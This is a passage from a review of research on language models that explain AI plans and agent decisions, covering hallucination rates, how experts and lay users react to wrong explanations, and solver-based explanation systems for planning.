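Scores varied widely between environments. Qwen3.5 scored 0.99 on the river crossing and 0.98 on the water jugs, but only 0.59 on job-shop scheduling, the environment most like industrial planning. Gemma 4 31B had the best average on job-shop scheduling, 0.64, compared with 0.53 for random answers. With 20 cases in each of seven categories, chance alone could just barely produce a gap that large. On randomly chosen cases, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.46 and random answers scored 0.50.

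The models did just as badly on individual questions about the schedules. Qwen3.5 identified the best action in 25% of the difficult cases, compared with 30% for random answers. All three models scored exactly 0.50 when asked whether a group of states contained a dead end. Half the groups did, so a model would get that score by always giving the same answer. A model that can't identify the best next job has no sound basis for explaining why a scheduler chose it.

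The averages are less exact than the answer key. Gross and Spieker say that a stated probability counts as correct only if it equals the computed one. But random answers scored between 0.45 and 0.75 on that question in the difficult cases, so the program presumably gave partial credit for near misses. In four environments, every score on the "more promising" and "safer" questions is either 0 or 1, which suggests that each score comes from a single pair of states. Gemma 4 31B scored 0 on the "safer" question in three of those environments. If each zero is one wrong answer, those three answers account for more than a third of its overall gap with Qwen3.5.

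The sample prompt in the paper gives the size of a grid and the positions of the exit and a trap, but not the odds of slipping, so nobody could work out from it that pushing against a wall is best. If the prompts in the experiment left out similar details, some of the errors come from the prompts rather than the models' reasoning.

### Explaining an agent from its behaviour

To count hallucinations in written explanations, researchers have to know why the agent acted. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, made sure of this by writing the agents' strategies themselves. Their main environment is a simulated search-and-rescue game with 20 rooms, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims who may be hidden underneath. Search agents explore every room before doing anything else, Rescue agents deal with rubble and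 victims as they find them, and Fixed agents follow a set route and ignore both. GPT-4 had to explain single actions without being given the strategy.

The researchers wanted a method that could explain any agent, even a neural network, from its observed behaviour alone. They first train a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no checks that ends in an action, to imitate the agent. A tree trained only on the agent's own runs goes wrong when a mistake leads it to a state unlike those in the runs. So they let the tree act, record what the agent would have done in the states the tree reaches, add those cases to the training data, and retrain it. This process is called distilling the policy into a tree.

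To explain an action, a program follows the tree's checks for the current state and writes each one as a sentence, such as "room (3, 4) contains rubble". This list is the decision path. If every check is about which rooms the agents have explored, the agent is probably ignoring rubble.

The researchers compared three prompts. One contained the decision path, another contained raw examples of the agent's behaviour (states paired with actions), and the third contained neither, so GPT-4 had only the current situation and the action. *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives hallucination rates for seven situations. The rates ranged from 0% to 15% with the decision path and from 12% to 60% with neither. Raw examples can also be compared in four of the situations.

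| Strategy and situation | Decision path | Raw examples | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, next move depends on strategy | 5% | 38% | 32% |
| Search, goal several steps away | 15% | 50% | 60% |
| Search, goal one step away | 8% | 38% | 32% |
| Fixed route | 5% | 57% | 30% |

Raw examples of the agent's behaviour sometimes led to more hallucinations than no evidence at all. Without such evidence, GPT-4's explanations were more cautious, and so less useful but also less often false.

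The prompts also differed in format as well as evidence. The decision path was written in plain sentences, while the other two prompts described the rooms in strings of ones and zeros to save space. In a pilot study for *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) could fit only five raw examples into the prompt. Some of the decision path's benefit may therefore come from its readable format.

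Without the decision path, GPT-4 tended to assume that the agents were there to rescue people. The researchers tested this with ambiguous states, in which the Search and Rescue strategies lead to the same action now but different ones next. When the true strategy was Rescue, GPT-4 identified it in 60% of cases with raw examples in place of the path and 70% with neither. When it was Search, GPT-4 never identified it with either prompt. With the decision path, it identified both strategies 90% of the time. Without the path, GPT-4 assumed that the agent was doing what an agent in that role would normally do, as the explainer for the German power grid did.

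An explanation can be free of hallucinations and still fail to identify the right reason. When an agent with the Search strategy was heading for a distant room, GPT-4 named the correct room in only 25% of explanations, even when it was given the decision path. Its hallucination rate there was 15%, so most of the explanations that failed to identify the room did not count as hallucinations. An explanation that simply left out the destination would not count as one, although naming the wrong room should.

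The advantage of the decision path also varied between games. When GPT-4 explained moves in Pacman, an LLM judge (a language model that grades the output of another) ranked the explanation written without either kind of evidence as the most correct in 40% of cases, and the one based on the decision path in 32%. The trees also imitate the agent imperfectly. They chose the same action as the agent between 83% and 100% of the time in the rescue game, but only 78% in Pacman. The researchers generated explanations only where the tree and the agent agreed, but a tree can choose the same action for a different reason.

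Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to use its own explanation to predict the agent's next action. They found no significant correlation between the number of hallucinations in an explanation and the accuracy of the prediction, though with so few situations they could easily have missed a weak one. Two results show how explanations can contain fewer hallucinations without leading to better predictions.

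With the Fixed strategy, explanations based on raw examples had the highest hallucination rate, yet they led to correct predictions 65% of the time, compared with 40% for the decision path. GPT-4 could see from the examples that the agent moved north and south, so it predicted the next step without understanding why the agent moved that way. When a Rescue agent was one step from its goal, GPT-4 used the decision path to identify the strategy every time and did not hallucinate, but it predicted the next action only 40% of the time because the path covers only the current action. A test that measures only whether an explanation helps to predict behaviour can therefore miss false reasons.

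### Finding the cause of a robot's decision

In *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025) gave language models all the information they needed to find the right answer, and the models still often missed it. Their simulated robot leads a memory exercise in which it shows the user a sequence of items, the user repeats the sequence, and the robot decides whether to continue, repeat it or stop. A behaviour tree controls these decisions. The robot works through the tree's checks and actions in a set order, and whether each one succeeds determines which comes next. The tree has 33 nodes, and the robot's decisions can depend on 26 variables, including the user's attention and frustration.

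To create questions with known answers, the researchers ran the exercise with a typical user and then again with one trait changed, such as frustration raised from 0 to 1. They found the first point at which the robot behaved differently and asked why it had, for example, ended the task instead of repeating the sequence. Only that trait had changed, so it must be a cause of the difference. They made 50 such comparisons for each of four traits, and the robot's behaviour differed in 196 of the 200.

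The prompt described the task, the variables and the tree, and included the log of the run and examples of correct explanations. The researchers asked two open models, phi4 (14 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-R1 32B, to give either one reason or several.

| Model and request | Named the changed trait | Answers with a variable that does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| phi4, one reason | 6% | 188 of 190 |
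| phi4, several reasons | 20% | 161 of 195 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, one reason | 45% | 8 of 195 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, several reasons | 53% | 31 of 179 |

Answers other than the changed trait can be correct. For example, an inattentive user also becomes less engaged, and that low engagement might lead the robot to change course. Love and colleagues therefore also measured how often a stated reason was any valid cause. DeepSeek-R1 did best, at 59%, when giving one reason. Love and colleagues' own program, which searches a causal model of the tree and the user, found the changed trait every time, though it listed an average of about ten explanations per question.

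The counts of nonexistent variables include near misses, such as "UserEngagementLevel" for the real variable "UserEngagement", which would hardly mislead anyone. They also include names that match nothing in the prompt, such as "SequenceEffectiveness", so 188 of 190 overstates how often phi4 made up a cause outright.

Asking for several reasons gave the models more chances to name the right cause, but also to name a variable that does not exist. The share of DeepSeek-R1's answers that named a non-existent variable rose from 4% to 17%. When its longer answers named a correct variable, they gave the logged value only 21% of the time. The researchers suggest that the models had trouble finding the right entry in a long log. A user who is told that the robot stopped because frustration was 0.4, when the logged value was 0.8, will know the right cause but misjudge how much frustration the robot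 tolerates.

### Recall or reasoning?

The river-crossing and water-jug puzzles are old and well known, so Qwen3.5 may have scored so highly on them because it had memorized the solutions. If so, those scores are weak evidence of how well it would explain a new plan. Memorization only partly fits its other scores, because Qwen3.5 scored lower on Frozen Lake, a standard exercise in research on learning agents, than on the less famous delivery and trading tasks (0.82 versus 0.90). Uncertainty may also explain some of the puzzles' higher scores, since the other five environments involve chance and the puzzles in their usual form do not.

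Disguising the problem is a more direct way to test for recall. In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026) collected 44 failures by an agent in Lunar Lander, another standard exercise, in which a spacecraft must land upright in a marked zone. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 to explain each failure, then removed the name from the prompt, reversed the representation of the spacecraft's state, and asked again. GPT-5, the LLM judge, rated the explanations of the disguised problem about as highly as the original explanations, or slightly higher.

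The models evidently did not need the problem's name to produce explanations that the judge approved of. But a model might still recognise the problem from its data, which include position, speed, angle and whether each of two legs is touching the ground. The judge, GPT-5, also graded its own answers along with those of the other models. One of the researchers read all the judged explanations and found the scores mostly reliable, which is somewhat reassuring, though an exact answer key would be a stronger check.

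The same study suggests a longer description does not solve the problem. When the researchers added the environment's documentation to the prompt, average scores fell on all six measures, mainly because the explanations became less concise and followed the instructions less closely. The effect on correctness was small and varied by model. Llama 3.2, the weakest of the three, had a higher median score with the documentation, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 did better without it.

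General knowledge can also make explanations worse. In the search-and-rescue game, rubble does not block the agents' way, but GPT-4 treated it as an obstacle. It also reversed the game's north and south. Zhang and colleagues had to correct both errors in the prompt. Hiding a problem's name does not expose such errors. A better test would keep the familiar name, change a rule (for example, make the wolf eat the cabbage), and check whether the model's answers follow the new rule.

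In Gross and Spieker's tests, one model's average score ranges from 0.59 to 0.99 across seven small environments. That makes it hard to accept their argument that the scores indicate how far to trust the same language models where nobody can compute an exact answer. The method also needs a problem small enough to compute exactly, which rules out many real schedules. Most of the models in these studies are open and of modest size, and newer models have overtaken GPT-4 and GPT-5. Stronger models would probably make fewer errors, but these results can't show how many fewer. An organisation that wants an error rate for its own planner would learn more by building a small version of its own problem, computing the answers and testing the explainer it intends to use.

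## What do false explanations do to domain experts and end users?

An error in an explanation does harm only if someone believes it and acts on it, so the harm depends on the reader as well as the error rate. A domain expert can recognise a false statement about the field but usually not one about the planner's search, and an end user often can't recognise either. These limits follow from what each reader knows, but experiments are needed to learn how people behave when an explanation is wrong. Most of the informative experiments come from medicine and puzzle-solving, not planning.

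### What each reader can check

*Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation (with Appendix)* (Leigh, Letsios and colleagues, 2025) describes software that schedules field workers for utility companies. The dispatcher who oversees the schedule is a domain expert. The workers and their customers are end users, who may want to know why a worker has an extra job or why a visit is late.

In one of the paper's examples, two workers, here called Anna and Ben, share three jobs. Anna has jobs 1 and 3, and Ben has job 2. Each worker's day is scored as half the working time plus half the distance travelled, and the scheduler searches for the schedule that makes the higher score as low as possible. Anna's score is about 88 and Ben's is 43. Job 3 would take Ben twice as long as it takes Anna.

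Suppose the dispatcher asks why Anna has job 3, and an explainer replies that she is twice as fast at it, so giving it to Ben would make the schedule worse. The dispatcher can check only the first claim, that Anna is faster, and because it is true, has no obvious reason to doubt the second. But giving job 3 to Ben would improve the schedule. Anna's day would total 65 and Ben's 73, so the larger total would fall from 88 to 73. Swapping jobs 1 and 2 would do even better, at 65.

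| Statement in an explanation | Dispatcher | Worker or customer |
|---|---|---|
| Anna has job 3 | Can read it in the schedule | Can check only their own jobs or appointment |
| Only Anna may drive the van | Knows it or can look it up | Ben knows about his own licence; a customer knows nothing |
| Giving job 3 to Ben would make the schedule worse | Has to calculate the alternative | Has neither the data nor the scheduler |
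| The scheduler considered Ben and rejected him | Has to read the search record | Has no access to the record |

A dispatcher who believes the false answer approves a schedule they could have improved. A false answer can also lead a dispatcher to spoil a sound schedule. If Anna has a job for a good reason, but the explainer says she has it because Ben has no licence, a dispatcher who knows that Ben has one may move the job. The dispatcher can't tell from an error in the explanation whether the plan is wrong.

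The dispatcher may also repeat the explanation to Ben or to a customer, who will probably question it less because it comes from someone who knows the work. This is an argument about what is likely. The experiments below don't test what happens when an expert passes an explanation on to someone else, or measure how often a false reason leads a planner or dispatcher to change a sound plan.

### Working experts and real plans

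A study of air traffic controllers provides some direct evidence that experts can check claims about their field better than claims about a planner's search. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had controllers think aloud while they watched two programs direct simulated traffic. The programs were Hawk, which follows rules and chooses one instruction at a time, and Falcon, which plans for a group of aircraft together. When controllers selected an aircraft, the display marked the other aircraft that constrained its route, and for Falcon it also showed the planned routes.

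The controllers easily spotted mistakes about which aircraft mattered. Hawk had marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster aircraft was catching up with a slower one, and the controllers objected that the speed difference was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". They had more trouble understanding why a program acted as it did. Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that a competent controller would have returned to its own navigation, and the controllers said they didn't understand why. They liked seeing Falcon's complete plans but found them "a lot to interpret".

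The controllers also said they lost trust in a program as they saw it repeat a failure. A dispatcher who works with the same scheduler every day may learn to distrust it this way, but someone who gets only one plan and one explanation can't. The findings are preliminary. Procter and colleagues don't say how many controllers took part or how often each reaction occurred, and the explanations were marks on a screen, not sentences from a language model.

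Other studies with professionals address the question less directly. Leigh and colleagues tested their software with 28 employees of Terranova, the company that makes it, who solved scheduling problems faster and more accurately with the tool than by hand. A formal method produced the explanations. Because the study compared the tool with manual work, it doesn't separate the benefit of the explanations from that of the calculations behind them. In *U-Define*, six experts each tried a language-model planner on a task from their own profession and rated its usefulness and reliability, but such ratings can't reveal errors that the experts overlooked. Lera-Leri and colleagues have not yet run their user study, which will involve students rather than the staff who design degrees.

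There is little evidence from working experts, because these studies did not give planners, schedulers or controllers a false explanation written by a language model and record what they did with it.

End users have taken part in larger studies, including one by Fouilhé and colleagues in which 66 of the 131 participants used the conversational version of the system. In *The value of real-time automated explanations in stochastic planning*, Goldman, Bustin and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people simulated rides in an automated car. Participants reported less misunderstanding when the display included notifications computed from the planner's reasoning. Trust rose significantly only in a narrower group, which included people over 60 who had used driver-assistance features and did not already distrust them. The study measured how well people felt they understood the car, but people can also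 feel they understand a false explanation.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, lists one experiment in which people planned trips, among other tasks, with a language model whose answers contained planted misinformation. The experiment recorded whether people copied text, how deeply they read and how often they returned to the answers. These measures don't show whether the planned trips would have worked.

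### An explanation that gives the answer away

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* tested more directly whether explanations help people judge plans. Thirty people recruited online read plans for a robot that uses two grippers to carry balls between rooms. Each person judged two plans from a traditional planner, which was always right, and two from each of three versions of a GPT-4o planner, which were right half the time. One GPT-4o version included explanations, and another let participants choose a step from which GPT-4o would rewrite the plan.

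Participants correctly accepted or rejected an average of 1.52 of the basic GPT-4o planner's two plans without explanations and 1.76 with them (p = .020). Taken at face value, this is a good outcome, because participants judged the plans better while their trust in the planner did not change significantly.

But the researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and each one stated correctly whether the plan worked. A typical one said that the plan was wrong because the robot never moved ball 4 to room 1. Participants read the explanation before they judged the plan, whereas with the basic planner they judged it before they learned the verdict. Anyone who believed the explanations would have scored 2 out of 2. The average was 1.76, so people got about one judgment in eight wrong even after reading the correct answer. The study therefore measures how often people follow a true verdict. It doesn't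 test how they would respond to a false one, or to a language model's own account of its plan.

On a seven-point trust scale, participants gave the traditional planner 5.68 and the basic GPT-4o planner 3.97 before they learned whether each plan worked, so they had some ability to tell good plans from bad. The chance to revise a plan may have weakened this ability. Trust in that version ended at 4.45, compared with 3.85 for the basic planner, while participants judged an average of only 1.38 of its two plans correctly. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the pattern would fit people assuming that a revised plan must be better.

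### When the advice is wrong

A study must include bad advice to test whether explanations help people resist it. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in three experiments with university students, reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. None of the experiments involved plans, but the students similarly had to decide whether to accept an answer they could not easily work out for themselves.

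In the smallest experiment, 27 students worked on visual puzzles, choosing the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation in words or as a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% once they saw the AI's answer, but the explanation did not improve it further (48.8%). The explanation did raise their confidence, which on a scale from 1 to 5 was 3.66 alone, 3.61 after the AI's answer, and 3.81 after the explanation.

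In the next experiment, 100 students in five groups of 20 each attempted ten puzzles. One group worked alone, and the other four saw answers from an AI that was wrong on four of the ten. Cohen and colleagues measured recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers that students replaced with the right one. Students recovered 16.2% of the time (about 13 of 80) when a language model explained the answer, and 37.5% of the time (30 of 80) when they instead saw the probability that the AI gave each option.

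The evidence is too weak to conclude that a confidence figure protects people better than an explanation. The difference in recovery across the groups was not statistically significant (p = .055). The explanations and the answers they supported came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a network built for these puzzles, so the two groups also saw different wrong answers. To recover, a student had to reject the AI's answer and then solve a kind of puzzle that people working alone got right only 24.6% of the time. Similarly, someone who distrusts a schedule still has to find a better one.

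The ranking changed with logic questions from the US law school admission test. Eighty students each answered ten questions, and the AI was again wrong on four of them.

| Support shown with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
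| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who read the language model's explanations were more accurate than the AI, which scored 60%, and significantly more accurate than every other group. Their advantage in recovery is less certain because the paper reports the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which looks like a copying error.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations in words are better suited to verbal arguments than to visual patterns, though the two experiments also used different models and explanations. A student can check a sentence about a logic question against the text of the question. Users can check some explanations of plans against the plan, such as a statement that the match comes after the shopping, but they can't check claims about alternative plans this way.

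Other experiments suggest that explanations mainly make people more willing to agree. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on a language model's right and wrong answers alike. Explanations also made people less likely to ask a follow-up question, which is worrying for a planning system that depends on users to probe its answers. Length alone may have a similar effect. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made 301 participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that, in an experiment on screening entries to a social-impact competition, recommendations alone improved evaluators' decisions, while adding a written explanation made evaluators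 more compliant without improving their decisions.

### Does expertise protect the reader?

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared lay people with doctors. As in many planning explainers, one program made the decision, here a diagnosis from a photograph, and a language model (GPT-4V) then explained it. The 623 lay participants each judged whether 12 skin marks were harmless moles or melanomas, first alone and then with an AI that was right about ten of them, or in the reverse order.

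When the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 14.6 percentage points if they saw only its answer and by 21.1 points if they also read the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy rose by 8.6 and 13.4 points respectively. The AI was usually right, so people who also read the explanation still gained more overall (7.7 points compared with 4.8). If those effects stayed the same at other error rates, adding explanations would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. An organisation that looks only at the average could therefore adopt explanations that make people less accurate when the AI is wrong.

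The explanations mostly interpreted ambiguous features to fit the wrong diagnosis, for instance by describing a mole as asymmetrical. They seldom mentioned signs that were not in the photograph, so a check for invented facts would miss most of these errors. It would also miss a planning explanation that uses correct numbers to justify a bad decision.

Wrong advice had almost no effect on the accuracy of 153 primary care physicians. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them, which may be true, but the physicians had a much harder task. They had to name the condition from the photograph without a list to choose from, and alone they were right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence for the conclusion. More of the students than of the physicians were right only when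 the AI was right, which suggests that the students deferred to it more.

The share of physicians who deferred in this way was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's diagnosis and the language model's explanation before making their own judgment. For planning, this is a reason to ask dispatchers what they think of a schedule before they read the explanation for it.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that explanations help experts. The study randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no reasoning, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step argument for a single diagnosis. Radiologists given the step-by-step argument were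 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those given a diagnosis with little or no reasoning.

Spitzer and colleagues attribute the benefit of step-by-step explanations to radiologists catching GPT-4's mistakes when they could see its reasoning. Their figures only partly support that. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time when it came with a step-by-step argument, compared with 63% to 80% when it was the first choice in a ranked list and 25% to 31% when it came with hardly any explanation. The argument therefore protected them no better than a nearly unexplained diagnosis did. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases compared with 75%). The benefit remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4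 did equally well in every format. That restriction removed the cases where GPT-4's help could have made the most difference, so neither analysis settles whether its higher accuracy explains the benefit.

Errors in the argument had little effect on whether radiologists followed GPT-4's diagnosis. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the argument was correct and 94.0% if it was not. They seem to have judged the conclusion much more than the reasons for it. A dispatcher who did the same would approve a good schedule but misunderstand why it was good, which could do harm the next time they had to change a schedule.

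Citations can make experts easier to mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians used a language model that cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Over 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

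In 48 of the decisions, the physician began with the right answer and the model had the wrong one. Physicians who thought that none of the citations supported the model kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with only 8 of 23 among those who thought that at least one did. The citations may not account for the whole gap, because the researchers did not vary them at random and physicians whom the model had already persuaded may have judged its sources more favorably.

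### The format people like and the format they can check

An explanation of a plan can be a single paragraph, a sequence of steps or an outline with details under each heading. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting a language model's reasoning. The researchers took problems in arithmetic, logic and factual reasoning that GPT-5 had answered correctly and planted a single error in some of the solutions. They then asked 50 people, recruited through university classes, to find the error.

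| Format | Chosen as favourite | Found the planted error | Saw an error in a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Most common of several solutions | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan, followed by its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, applied to the problem | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

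The plan-like format was the most popular, but people found only 57.1% of the errors in it. Plain steps did best on both measures of checking. People found nearly as many errors in another structured format, which split the solution into a series of smaller problems. But they also saw errors in 20.8% of the correct solutions in that format, even though more people chose it than any other as the best for locating mistakes. In planning, such a false alarm could lead someone to change a plan that was fine.

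These percentages are based on few readings. Each person saw each format only once in this part of the study, so each format had at most 50 readings, divided between correct and faulty solutions. False-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% would fit 2 out of 26 readings and 5 out of 24. The "plans" in the study are also outlines of how to solve a problem, not schedules that somebody has to carry out. The study is therefore better evidence that a format's popularity is a poor guide to its usefulness than that any one format is best for explaining plans.

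Ease of checking may matter more than format. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes maze-solving research which suggests that people make fewer mistakes from over-reliance when engaging with an explanation is worth the effort. A maze is close to a route-planning problem, and a person can check a suggested path by tracing it, but few people could check a schedule for 50 workers so easily.

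Another approach is to give people reasons to doubt the AI when they trust it too much. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) gave people explanations supporting the AI's answer when their trust was low and arguments against it when their trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20% among lay people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Forced pauses also reduced over-reliance. For a schedule, the argument against the AI's answer could be the best alternative the planner can find, with its cost. Anna and Ben's dispatcher would then have seen that the schedule could cost 65 instead of 88, regardless of what the explainer said about who was faster.

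## Does it help if a solver computes the reasons and the language model only words them?

A planner can compute the best alternative to a schedule and its cost, whereas a language model can only guess them. Many explanation systems therefore compute the reasons with a solver, a program that finds an arrangement meeting a set of constraints or proves that none exists. They use a language model only to translate the question and word the answer. Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024) built such a system and, in *TRACE-cs*, call its explanations "provably trustworthy". Whether that is true depends on how much of the finished explanation the proof covers.

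### Planning again with the alternative forced in

A planner can answer "why not X?" without a language model. The method that Krarup and colleagues published in 2021 turns the question into a constraint and has the planner plan again. If a user asks why the warehouse robot Tom does not load a certain pallet, the program adds a new fact to the planning model, "Tom has loaded this pallet", which only the loading action can make true. It also adds this fact to the goals, so every plan that meets them must include that action. The planner needs no changes, so an organisation can keep the one it already trusts. Another program checks the new plan against the original planning model, and the interface shows the old and new plans side by side, with added, removed and rescheduled actions in different colours. The user can then add more constraints and compare again.

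The action may serve no purpose in the new plan, as when Tom lifted a pallet and put it straight back down. In another example, the user asks why Tom does not prepare shelf 4 to receive pallets. In the new plan he prepares it but never uses it, and the plan takes 23.004 time units instead of 20.003. The researchers then required the preparation to contribute to a goal. In the resulting plan, Tom carries a pallet to shelf 4, puts it down, picks it up again and takes it to its destination, which takes 29.003 time units in total. Preparing the shelf is now formally necessary, because Tom can't put a pallet on an unprepared shelf, but the stop there is pointless. The user can't learn from either plan whether shelf 4 could have been useful.

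The comparison also depends on how well the planner searches. Krarup and colleagues point out that planners often return a valid plan rather than the best one, and sometimes run out of time or memory before they find any. An alternative can therefore look worse than it is. If the planner finds no plan in three minutes and the language model writes that the alternative is impossible, the explanation is a hallucination even though the planner's result was correct.

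Even when both plans are the best possible, they show only what the alternative would cost. The user still has to work out why.

### Conflict sets and correction sets

A different kind of computation finds which goals conflict. It identifies conflict sets, the smallest groups of goals that no plan can meet together, and correction sets. Removing all the goals in a correction set makes the remaining goals achievable, but removing only some of them does not.

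The parent's three goals of shopping (S), cooking dinner (C) and the match (M) form eight combinations, including the empty set. Plans exist for all of them except {C, M} and {S, C, M}. Only {C, M} is a conflict set, because {S, C, M} is still impossible after dropping the shopping.

To find the correction sets, we start from all three goals and remove as little as possible to make the rest fit together. Dropping either dinner or the match is enough, because shopping fits with each of them. Dropping the shopping is not, because dinner and the match still clash. The correction sets are therefore {C} and {M}.

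Every correction set contains at least one goal from every conflict set, because a conflict remains until one of its goals is dropped. *IPEXCO* (Eifler and Fouilhé, 2025) gives the example of three parcels and only enough fuel to deliver any two. The three deliveries form the only conflict set, so each delivery on its own is a correction set.

A program can answer questions by searching these sets. Suppose the parent's plan contains the shopping and the match, and the parent asks, "Can I cook dinner?" The program looks for conflict sets made up only of dinner and goals that the plan already meets. It finds {C, M}, so the answer is no, because the parent would have to give up the match. If it had found no such set, the parent could have cooked dinner without giving up the shopping or the match. For "How can I find time to cook dinner?", the program looks for correction sets that keep dinner.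 It finds {M}, so the parent would have to give up the match.

### A conversation with the solver behind it

Fouilhé and colleagues built their conversational system on these sets. It combines a conventional planner with four language-model components, all running GPT-4.1-mini. One classifies the question and matches it to known goals, one translates new goals into formal ones, and one words the answers. The fourth suggests questions, and was added because lay users in a pilot study struggled to come up with their own. The component that words the answers receives the question, the goals and the relevant conflict and correction sets. Its prompt instructs it to use only this information and warns that it has no access to the plan or to how much the user values each goal.

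In a test of the system, 131 lay participants recruited online planned a family's day with 19 goals, from a piano lesson to mowing the grass. The goals had 224 conflict sets and 313 correction sets. Each goal was worth 1 to 3 points, 37 in total, but no plan could earn more than 27. Reaching 27 meant giving up six goals, including the parent's drink with friends, which was worth 3 points. Participants had 15 minutes and earned a bonus based on their score. They could see which goals a plan met but not the plan itself, so they had to rely on the explanations.

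The researchers gave 66 participants the chat. The other 65 chose from a menu of fixed questions and received answers from templates, which are ready-made sentences with the goal names filled in.

| Measure | Chat | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Participants who reached 27 | 10 of 66 | 9 of 65 |
| Average time | 13.9 minutes | 14.0 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

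The difference in scores between the chat and template groups was not statistically significant, even though chat users drew on nearly twice as many computed answers. Chat users asked half as many questions, but a single question such as "Can I add any other goals?" could trigger many queries, and they averaged 41.7 queries per person.

Chat users gave the explanations significantly higher ratings than template users did for helping them improve their plans and making the task less difficult. Chat users who asked more questions also tended to score higher on the task (a correlation of 0.33), but the template group showed no such tendency. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that people benefit more from the chat when they engage with it. The correlation could also arise because more capable or more motivated people both ask more questions and plan better.

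Both groups used the same solver, so the study can't show whether a solver makes explanations truer. The researchers also did not measure how often the chat misstated the solver's answer. The 91% accuracy in understanding questions may be too favourable, because participants picked 61.7% of their questions from the system's own suggestions, which are presumably easier to classify. If the 100 questions the researchers reviewed had the same mix, about 38 were in the user's own words. If all nine errors were among those 38, the accuracy on them was only about 76%.

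A language model can answer follow-up questions without consulting the solver. In a sample conversation from Eifler and Fouilhé, the user asks for the conflicts and gets a list of three. The user then asks whether one goal appears in all of them, and whether removing it would be enough to resolve them. The language model correctly answers yes to both, naming the delivery of groceries to a grandmother. The planner had computed the list, but the language model worked out both answers from it on its own. A reader can check that reasoning when there are three conflicts, but the user study had 224, and participants could not see the list the model was using.

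### Reasons made of constraints

A conflict set lists the goals that clash but not why they clash. If the parent asks why dinner and the match can't both happen, a language model has to infer the cause from the names of the goals, because {C, M} contains no information about the evening. Lera-Leri and colleagues avoid this gap in their degree planner by collecting constraints instead of goals.

When a student asks why Programming Fundamentals is not in semester 4, the program adds constraints requiring the course to be in that semester and the new plan to be at least as good as the original. The solver then looks for a plan that meets all the constraints. If it finds one, the program reports that the student's alternative is just as good. This happens with the question about semester 3, for which a language model on its own invented a prerequisite. If there is no such plan, the solver returns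 a minimal set of constraints that can't all hold. If that set includes the quality requirement, the alternative is possible but worse; otherwise, the degree rules forbid it.

For semester 4, the solver returns eight rules that clash with the student's suggestion. A program uses expert-written templates to turn each rule into a sentence, and links any two that concern the same decision, such as when to take Programming Techniques. Lera-Leri and colleagues call the result a graph of reasons and prove that it is always connected. If it were split into separate pieces, the pieces would have no decisions in common. Each piece could be satisfied by itself, because the set is minimal, so all of them could be satisfied at once and there would be no clash.

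GPT-4o then writes the explanation from the sentences and the links. The researchers tested whether the links help by comparing 65 pairs of explanations about degree plans and 65 pairs about project schedules. In each pair, one explanation was written with the links and the other without them.

| Measure | With links | Without links |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons mentioned, degree plans | 84% | 64% |
| Reasons mentioned, project schedules | 85% | 69% |
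| Average length, degree plans | 82 words | 62 words |
| Average length, project schedules | 107 words | 85 words |

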